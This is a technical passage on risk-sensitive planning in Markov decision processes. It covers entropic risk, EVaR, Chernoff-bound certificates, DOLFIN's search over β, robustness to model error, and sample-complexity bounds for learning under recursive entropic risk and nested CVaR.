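To find the breakpoints without trying every β, the algorithm uses the gap between the best action and the runner-up. Let U₁ and U₂ be the entropic risks of these two actions at the current β, and let M be the highest possible remaining cost. If β rises by ε, no action's risk falls, so every other action stays at U₂ or above. The best action's risk rises to at most (βU₁ + εM)/(β + ε), since exp(εX) never exceeds exp(εM). The best action therefore remains best as long as

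ε ≤ β(U₂ − U₁)/(M − U₂),

and the search can jump that far. At β = 0 this formula gives no jump, but Hoeffding's lemma does. If the mean costs differ by Δ and all costs lie within a range R, the first jump can be 8Δ/R².

At the choice state of the running example, the means are 4 and 5 and the range is 8, so the first jump is to β = 0.125. There the two risks are 4.96 and 5, and the next jump is 0.0016. Jumps shrink near a breakpoint, so the algorithm needs a minimum step. With a minimum step of 0.001, the search evaluates seven values of β before it detects the switch. An even grid with the same spacing would need about 130.

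In a problem with several periods, the remaining cost depends on later actions, which also change with β. The full algorithm, DOLFIN, therefore works backwards from the last period. It starts with one interval of β and splits it wherever the best action in some state changes. In the period before, it searches each piece separately, because the later actions don't change with β within a piece.

DOLFIN tracks the whole distribution of the remaining cost and returns the distribution of C under every policy on the front. The planner can then compute the catastrophe probability, VaR or CVaR of each policy and choose the best. Minimising the Chernoff bound selects the policy with the lowest bound, but another policy on the front may have a lower catastrophe probability.

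### What a fixed grid would cost

A planner could instead solve the entropic problem on a fixed grid of β. Suppose that every policy has a probability of at least p of overshooting the threshold by at least d. The Chernoff bound is then at least p exp(βd), which passes 1 once β exceeds log(1/p)/d, so the grid can stop there. The paper scales costs to lie between −1 and 1 per step and shifts them so that the threshold is zero. Over H steps, a spacing of 2 log(1 + ε)/H then gives a bound within a factor 1 + ε of the best one. The number of grid points is

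H log(1/p) / (2d log(1 + ε)).

For H = 10, p = 10⁻⁶, d = 1 and ε = 0.01, the planner has to solve about 6,900 entropic problems. If the front has 20 policies, nearly all of these problems would return a policy the planner already has.

*Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, gives a count of this waste for the EVaR grid described earlier. The test problem has four states, two actions, ten steps and 16 policies on its front.

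| Tolerance in EVaR | Evaluations, grid alone | Evaluations, grid with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 117 | 117 |
| 0.03 | 1,281 | 675 |
| 0.01 | 11,514 | 1,411 |
| 0.003 | 127,923 | 2,371 |

The jumps reduce the work by a factor of 54 at the tightest tolerance but not at all at a loose one. The method must still store distributions, whose size can grow exponentially with the horizon, as can the table that a planner with memory needs. Marthe acknowledges that the method is no more efficient than exact VaR planning when those distributions are the bottleneck. The distributions are small for the store because each period's profit is a whole number between −23 and 27, so ten periods allow at most 501 different totals.

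### How often each policy fails

The table gives the probability that total profit is at most a given fraction of μ*. The last row is the exact optimum, achieved by a policy that also tracks the profit so far.

| Method | 0.25 μ* | 0.33 μ* | 0.5 μ* | 0.66 μ* | 0.75 μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 0.0000126 | 0.000084 | 0.00326 | 0.0391 | 0.0878 |
| Lowest Chernoff bound | 0.0000233 | 0.000118 | 0.00328 | 0.0391 | 0.0878 |
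| Risk-neutral | 0.000111 | 0.000424 | 0.00573 | 0.0462 | 0.0977 |
| Nested threshold probability | 0.00154 | 0.00837 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum with memory | 0.00000063 | 0.0000082 | 0.000785 | 0.0165 | 0.0447 |

The front contains both the risk-neutral policy and the Chernoff policy, so its best policy must do at least as well as either, and only the size of the difference is informative. At a quarter of μ*, the risk-neutral policy fails about nine times as often as the best policy on the front, and the Chernoff policy nearly twice as often. At three quarters of μ*, the front and the Chernoff bound give the same result, and the risk-neutral policy fails only 11% more often.

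Letting orders depend on past profit matters more than the choice of β. At a quarter of μ*, the best entropic policy fails 20 times as often as the optimal policy, and at three quarters about twice as often. An entropic policy orders the same amount for two stores with the same stock in the same period, whatever they have earned so far. Profits here are large and noisy in every period, so two such stores are often at very different distances from the threshold.

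The factor of 20 is uncertain. Marthe's thesis repeats the other rows but gives a lower optimum, 0.000000067 at a quarter of μ*, which would make the factor about 190. Two of the thesis's five values for the optimum match the paper's values at the next lower threshold, so the thesis's row may be misaligned.

The nested policy applies the threshold probability at every step, and it does worse than ignoring risk. When the threshold is half of μ* or higher, it fails in every run, probably because it applies a threshold meant for ten periods to a single period. An empty store can earn at most 17 in one period, well below half of μ*, so every order looks certain to fail and the recursion cannot distinguish between them. A threshold probability also lacks the translation property on which nested recursions rely. The result is therefore evidence against nesting this criterion, but it is weak evidence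 about nested CVaR.

### VaR and CVaR of the profit

The second comparison reuses the same 20 policies. The Chernoff policy is now the one with the best EVaR, and the nested policy applies VaR or CVaR at every step.

| Method | VaR, α = 0.05 | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 37 | 40 | 32.54 | 35.56 | 45.03 |
| Best EVaR | 36 | 40 | 32.28 | 35.46 | 45.03 |
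| Risk-neutral | 36 | 40 | 31.45 | 34.68 | 44.74 |
| Nested measure | 35 | 38 | 30.00 | 33.80 | 44.89 |

The differences are small. At α = 0.05 the front improves on the risk-neutral CVaR by about one unit of profit, or 3.5%, although it cuts the rarest failures by a factor of nine. Events that happen once in 10,000 runs barely change an average over the worst 5% of runs, so this table is of little use to a planner who worries about such events.

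Nested CVaR has a worse total-cost tail than the risk-neutral policy at α = 0.05 and 0.1, and a slightly better one at α = 0.5. Zhang and Godin, and the Brazilian planners, also found a worse tail when they tightened the one-step level.

The table has no row for the optimum with memory, and Marthe reports numerical problems in computing it. The failure probabilities still give a lower bound on its VaR. With memory, the profit is at most three quarters of μ* in only 4.47% of runs, and three quarters of μ* is at least 39. The VaR at α = 0.05 is therefore at least 40, compared with 37 for the front. The paper's conclusion that its method beats earlier ones holds for the methods in the table, but not for exact planning with memory.

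### A problem where memory does not help

The second test is a grid world in which an agent has 15 steps to walk to a goal along the edge of a cliff. Each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3 according to the paper's main text, or 0.1 according to its appendix and the thesis. Falling costs 0.5, and reaching the goal at step h earns 1 − h/30. With β stated in cost terms, the agent takes the long way round at β = 5. At β = 10 it stays away from the edge and doesn't try to reach the goal.

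| Method | P(fall) | P(goal not reached) |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 0.0372 | 0.0465 |
| Lowest Chernoff bound | 0.0385 | 0.0467 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.0450 | 0.0484 |
| Optimum | 0.0372 | 0.0465 |

The paper gives the Chernoff policy's probability of a fall as 0.0338, which is impossible because it is below the lowest achievable probability. The table uses the corrected value from the thesis.

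The front attains the optimum in both columns. The agent has no costs or earnings until it falls or arrives, so the accumulated total is zero at every decision and remembering it doesn't help. However, the entropic bounds are looser when the total takes few values. At α = 0.1, the policy with the best EVaR has a CVaR of −0.08 in profit terms, worse than the risk-neutral policy's 0.08, while the best policy on the front reaches 0.11.

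The nested baseline has a VaR and CVaR of −0.5 at every level tested, including α = 0.5, so it falls in at least half of its runs. An agent that minimised nested CVaR at α = 0.5 could walk away from the edge, so these results seem to come from a fault in the baseline or in how it handles ties.

The front can miss the best policy even where memory doesn't help. Suppose the choice state of the running example has a third option, which costs 4 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. Its mean cost is 5.6, so its entropic risk is above the sure cost of 5 at every β and it never joins the front. Yet with this option the cost reaches a threshold of 5 in only 5% of all runs, compared with 25% for the gamble and 50% for the sure cost. Capping costs at the threshold, as described for the Chernoff bound, would bring this option onto the front at large β. Capping single costs would change nothing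 in the store, because no single period's loss comes near the overall failure threshold once profits are shifted to non-negative costs.

Marthe doubts that a useful general error bound for the front can be proved, and notes that the tests cover only small problems with known transition probabilities. The factor of 20 comes from one store with one set of prices. With at most 501 totals for each of 11 stock levels, a planner there could compute the exact optimal policy and use it directly, and one table over remaining thresholds would cover every threshold in the comparison. The case for the front depends on larger problems, where the planner would have to approximate the stored distributions and could no longer compute the optimum to measure how far the front's policy falls short of it.

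## When the transition probabilities are estimated or wrong

Marthe's tests, like every recursion and certificate so far, used the true transition probabilities. In practice, a planner uses a model P estimated from data or built into a simulator, while the actual runs follow some other distribution Q. Entropic risk limits how much this mismatch can raise the mean cost, but it protects much less against a rise in the probability of catastrophe.

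### The mean cost under a wrong model

The penalty formula given earlier for one step of entropic risk also holds for the whole run:

ERM(C; β) = sup over Q of { E_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P)/β }.

Here Q ranges over distributions of whole runs. Rearranged, this is the bound behind the dual form of EVaR, which holds for every Q at once:

E_Q[C] ≤ ERM(C; β) + KL(Q‖P)/β.

The planner can compute the first term on the right from P alone. Moharrami and colleagues give this robustness as a reason to use exponential cost when a learner trains in one environment and is deployed in another. They argue that mean–variance criteria and CVaR do not fully capture it, although CVaR's dual form gives it a robustness of its own.

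In the running example, suppose the true model is within a KL divergence of 0.1 of the assumed one. With the best β for each policy, the bound on the mean is 3.65 for the gamble and 3.60 for the sure cost, although the gamble has the lower mean under P. A planner who expects errors of this size should therefore take the sure cost. These bounds are also the two policies' EVaRs at α = exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

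A divergence limit of 0.1 is strict for a long run, because the divergences of the steps add up. If a model has 100 independent steps that each incur a cost with probability 0.1, the limit allows a divergence of 0.001 per step, so the true probability can be at most about 0.114.

For runs that never end, the same bound holds per step. The machine with the slow repair has a certain equivalent of 0.310 per step at β = log 1.8 ≈ 0.588. If the true chain differs from the model by a relative entropy of at most 0.112 per step, the machine is broken at most half of the time (0.310 + 0.112/0.588 ≈ 0.50). The tilted chain described earlier, which breaks and recovers each with probability 0.25 per step, reaches this limit exactly.

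The guarantee disappears if a transition has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P, because the divergence is then infinite. A model estimated from raw counts gives zero probability to every transition not yet observed. The divergence is also larger for policies that spend more time in badly modelled states. Optimising against P may favour such policies, because some of the errors make those states look better than they are.

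### The catastrophe probability under a wrong model

The catastrophe probability is the mean of a cost of 1 that the agent incurs only in a catastrophe, so the same formula applies to it. If P gives the catastrophe a probability of p, the largest probability q that a model at a given divergence can give it solves

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = KL(Q‖P).

If the planner has certified that an event has probability p = 0.000001, a divergence of 0.1 gives q = 0.0119, so the event can happen in about 1.2% of runs.

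| Probability under P | Largest true probability, KL = 0.01 | Largest true probability, KL = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.82% | 3.7% |
| One in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| One in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% |

A certificate a thousand times stricter barely halves the worst case, because relative entropy averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the runs of Q. Making the catastrophe 12,000 times as likely contributes log 12,000, about 9.4, but only in the 1.2% of runs where the catastrophe happens.

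Testing in the real environment would probably reveal an error this large, since 250 runs would have a 95% chance of containing a catastrophe. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the certificate is wrong by a factor of 100, but the divergence is only 0.00036, and a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe takes about 30,000 runs.

A tail certificate still gives a useful bound if the model's relative error is small on every run. If the model gives the catastrophe probability p, and no run's true probability is more than K times its probability under the model, then the true probability of catastrophe is at most Kp. For example, if no transition in a 20-step run is more than 5% likelier than the model assumes, K is at most 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Certifying rare events therefore requires small relative errors on rare transitions, whose probabilities are the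 hardest to estimate that accurately.

### Estimating entropic risk from simulated runs

Suppose the simulator is perfect, but the planner estimates the ERM by averaging exp(βC) over simulated runs. Let the cost C be 1,000 with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, and let β = 0.02. The true expectation of exp(βC) is about 486, so the ERM is 309. As in the estimate of decay rates, 10,000 runs miss the catastrophe 99% of the time, and the estimated ERM is then 0. If the catastrophe occurs in exactly one run, the estimate is 540.

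*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* traces this difficulty to the variance of exp(βC) divided by its squared mean. This ratio equals the χ² divergence between the true distribution and the tilted distribution, which weights each run by exp(βC). In this example the catastrophe has a probability of 0.998 under the tilted distribution, and the divergence is about a million. Estimating the mean of exp(βC) to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs.

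Estimating the transitions and then running the recursion can require far less data than simulating the total cost directly when the catastrophe is a combination of common events. Suppose each of 100 independent steps incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.01. The probability of a total of 10 or more is about one in 13 million, too rare to observe in a simulation of feasible size. But 2,500 observed steps are enough to estimate the step probability with a relative standard error of 20%, and an error of that size changes the estimated probability of the catastrophe by a factor of five to eight. This approach depends on the steps being independent and identically distributed, and it does not help if the catastrophe comes from a single rare transition.

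### Why the data requirement is exponential

Most results on learning assume that the cost per step is between 0 and 1, and give the number of samples needed for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a discount factor γ, the value V of the next state is then between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so exp(βV) is between 1 and M = exp(B), where B = β/(1 − γ).

The hardest case is a transition that leads to the worst state with probability about 1/M. The rare outcome then contributes about as much to the expected exponential as all the others together. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, M is 148. If the next state costs 10 with probability 1/148 and nothing otherwise, the mean cost is 0.07 and the ERM is 1.38. If that probability were zero, the ERM would be zero. The learner needs several hundred samples to tell these two cases apart reliably.

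Lower bounds turn this into a proof. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* constructs problems in which every action leads to either a good or a bad permanent state, and two versions of a problem differ slightly in one probability. A learner with too few samples can't distinguish the versions, and no answer is accurate for both. For small ε, any algorithm that uses at most

(SAγ²/(c₁ε²)) · ((exp(B) − 3)/β²) · log(SA/(c₂δ))

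samples fails on some problem with S states and A actions, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. This holds even with a generative model, a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action. The exponential dependence on β and the horizon is therefore unavoidable in the worst case for recursive entropic risk, the criterion that keeps β fixed at every step.

The same paper gives an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then runs the recursion. Its values are accurate to ε after

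(2SAγ²/(ε²(1 − γ)²)) · ((exp(B) − 1)/β)² · log(2SA/δ)

samples. This grows like exp(2B), whereas the lower bound grows like exp(B). In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* removed the extra factor for the same algorithm. The older proof uses only the range of the exponentials, while the newer one uses their variance, which is at most about M/4 times the squared mean. For small ε the requirement becomes

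(32SAγ²/(ε²(1 − γ)²β²)) · (exp(B) + exp(−B) − 2) · log(2SA/δ).

This upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order 1/(1 − γ)². Under this analysis, finding a policy within ε of the best can take up to min(S, 1/(1 − γ)²) times as many samples as estimating the values accurately.

With 10 states, 2 actions, β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the older bound requires 188 billion samples and the newer one 20 billion. The newer bound has a constant 16 times as large, so the older one is better when B is below log 16, or about 2.8. In an experiment on an eight-state chain with γ = 0.95, the learner needed more data as β rose, and even the increase from β = 1 to β = 1.25 made a large difference.

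Capping costs reduces the number of samples needed. If the planner caps the values in the recursion at exp(βc), as described for the Chernoff bound, the relative variance is at most about exp(βc)/4, however long the run. But with non-negative costs, a Chernoff certificate of one in a million needs exp(βc) to be at least a million, so a rare transition can still require on the order of a million samples.

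### Learning by acting

A learner without a simulator has to reach a state before it can learn about it. Researchers first measured such learners by their regret over K episodes of H steps each. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* summarises the history. Fei and colleagues proved the first bounds in 2020, for the entropic risk of the whole total. The regret of their two algorithms is at most of order

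λ(βH²) √(H³S²AT) and λ(βH²) √(H⁴SAT), with λ(u) = (exp(3u) − 1)/u,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where T = KH is the number of steps. In 2021 they worked with the exponentials directly, which restores a Bellman recursion for the errors, and reduced the bound to

((exp(βH) − 1)/(βH)) √(H⁴S²AK).

For H = 20 and β = 0.5, the exponential factor fell from more than 10²⁵⁸ to about 2,200. The 2026 paper further reduces the leading dependence to exp(βH/2)/β, which fits the square root in a regret bound.

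It also gives matching bounds for finding a near-optimal policy. For small ε, the number of episodes is of order

(SAH/(β²ε²)) · ((exp(βG) − 1)²/exp(βG)) · log(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors, where G is the largest total reward that one episode can produce and is at most H. An algorithm attains this and some problems require it, so the exponential remains when the learner explores for itself.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

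In many dangerous settings the planner is not allowed to experiment. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies a planner who has only N recorded transitions from someone else's policy. The algorithm adds a penalty to the cost of each action, and the penalty shrinks as the data contain more examples of that action. An action with no examples receives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), the worst possible total cost.

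With β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, 10 states, 2 actions and a million transitions, an action needs about 11,000 examples before its penalty falls below that maximum. For small ε, the algorithm's guarantee needs a dataset of order

SC(exp(B) + exp(−B) − 2) / (d(1 − γ)²β²ε²),

ignoring logarithms. The coefficient C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over states and actions, between how often the best policy uses a pair (counted as at most 1/S) and how often the dataset contains it. The number d is the smallest share of discounted time that the best policy spends in any state.

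Bahrami and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order SC(exp(B) + exp(−B) − 2)/((1 − γ)β²ε²), so the exponential factor in the upper bound is unavoidable here too. But d appears only in the upper bound. If the best policy never enters some state, d is zero and the upper bound is vacuous. This matters for safety because a good policy in a dangerous environment is likely to avoid some states altogether. The planner could delete such states from the model, but only after learning which ones they are. Bahrami and colleagues leave the removal of d as an open problem.

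### Nested CVaR needs less data

Deng and colleagues analyse nested CVaR with a generative model and find that the number of samples needed does not grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Their algorithm needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If α is at least γ, this falls to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the same order as for expected cost. They also prove a lower bound of order (1 − γα)SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²), so for small α the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1/α.

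One-step CVaR multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most 1/α, while entropic risk can multiply it by up to exp(B). CVaR is easier to learn because it gives less weight to rare disasters. For example, if a cost is 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, its one-step CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.01. A learner that never observes the disaster estimates 0, which is off by only 0.01 even though the estimate misses the disaster entirely.

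The polynomial bound also depends on the simulator. Deng and colleagues describe their bounds as tighter than earlier ones for learners who act in episodes, where a lower bound by Du and colleagues has a factor of (1/α)^(1/(1 − γ) − 1). At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is a billion. Both results can be true, because nested CVaR treats a state as certain to occur even if the agent reaches it only through nine successive events of probability 0.1. A simulator can start in that state, but an agent that must reach it by acting gets there about once in a billion episodes. The two settings are therefore not comparable on this point.

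When α is small enough for nested CVaR to equal the worst possible total, the number of samples needed scales as SA/p_min, where SA is the number of state–action pairs and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. It does not depend on the accuracy ε, because the learner only has to see every possible transition once. With 20 state–action pairs, each with one transition of probability one in a million, the learner needs about 6 million samples per pair to have a 95% chance of seeing every transition.

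### Putting the risk measure on the model

Benyamine and colleagues treat the transition probabilities as random and show that several established planning methods differ only in the risk measure they apply across models. Robust planning uses the worst model, percentile optimisation uses the VaR, and multi-model planning uses the average. Few of these measures have a recursion. Even optimising the average is NP-hard if the model is drawn once and kept, but it can be solved efficiently if a new model is drawn at every step.

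In *RASR*, Hau and colleagues criticise such methods for ignoring the randomness within a run. Their reduction to an entropic MDP with average transition probabilities also covers EVaR, through the usual search over β. The reduction requires that the model is redrawn at every step, which they assumed because it makes the problem easier to solve. They left fixed but unknown models for later work.

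Assuming that the model is redrawn at every step can invalidate a certificate. In the earlier 100-step example, the cost probability has a 0.001 chance of being 0.1 throughout the run instead of 0.01, so it averages 0.01009. With redrawing at every step, the Chernoff bound on the probability of a total cost of 10 or more is 0.0000006. If the model is drawn only once, the true probability is 0.00055, about a thousand times that bound.

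If the true model is fixed but unknown, a planner can evaluate a given policy by running the entropic recursion once for each candidate model and averaging the resulting values of E[exp(βC)]. In this example, the best bound is then 0.012, which is loose but valid. Choosing a policy is harder, because the agent's observations during a run are evidence about which model is true.

Taking the worst case over models instead keeps the recursion over the original states. Let U(s, a) be a set of plausible transition probabilities for each state and action:

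W(s) = min over a of { exp(βg(s, a)) · max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) W(s′) }.

Backward induction shows that exp(−βc) W at the start is an upper bound on P(C ≥ c) for the chosen policy under every model in the set, whether the model stays fixed or changes at each step. Suppose that 25 of 2,500 observed steps incurred the cost. The estimated step probability of 0.01 gives a Chernoff bound of 0.0000005 on the probability that the total is 10 or more. Using the 99.9% upper confidence limit on the step probability, about 0.018, raises the bound to 0.00009.

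That limit may fail in one dataset out of a thousand, which is a larger risk than the one it certifies. If the planner tightens the confidence level until the limit fails in only one dataset out of a million, the limit rises to 0.023 and the bound to 0.0007. So there are too few data to certify a risk close to one in a million, even though the recursion would return such a number from the estimate alone.
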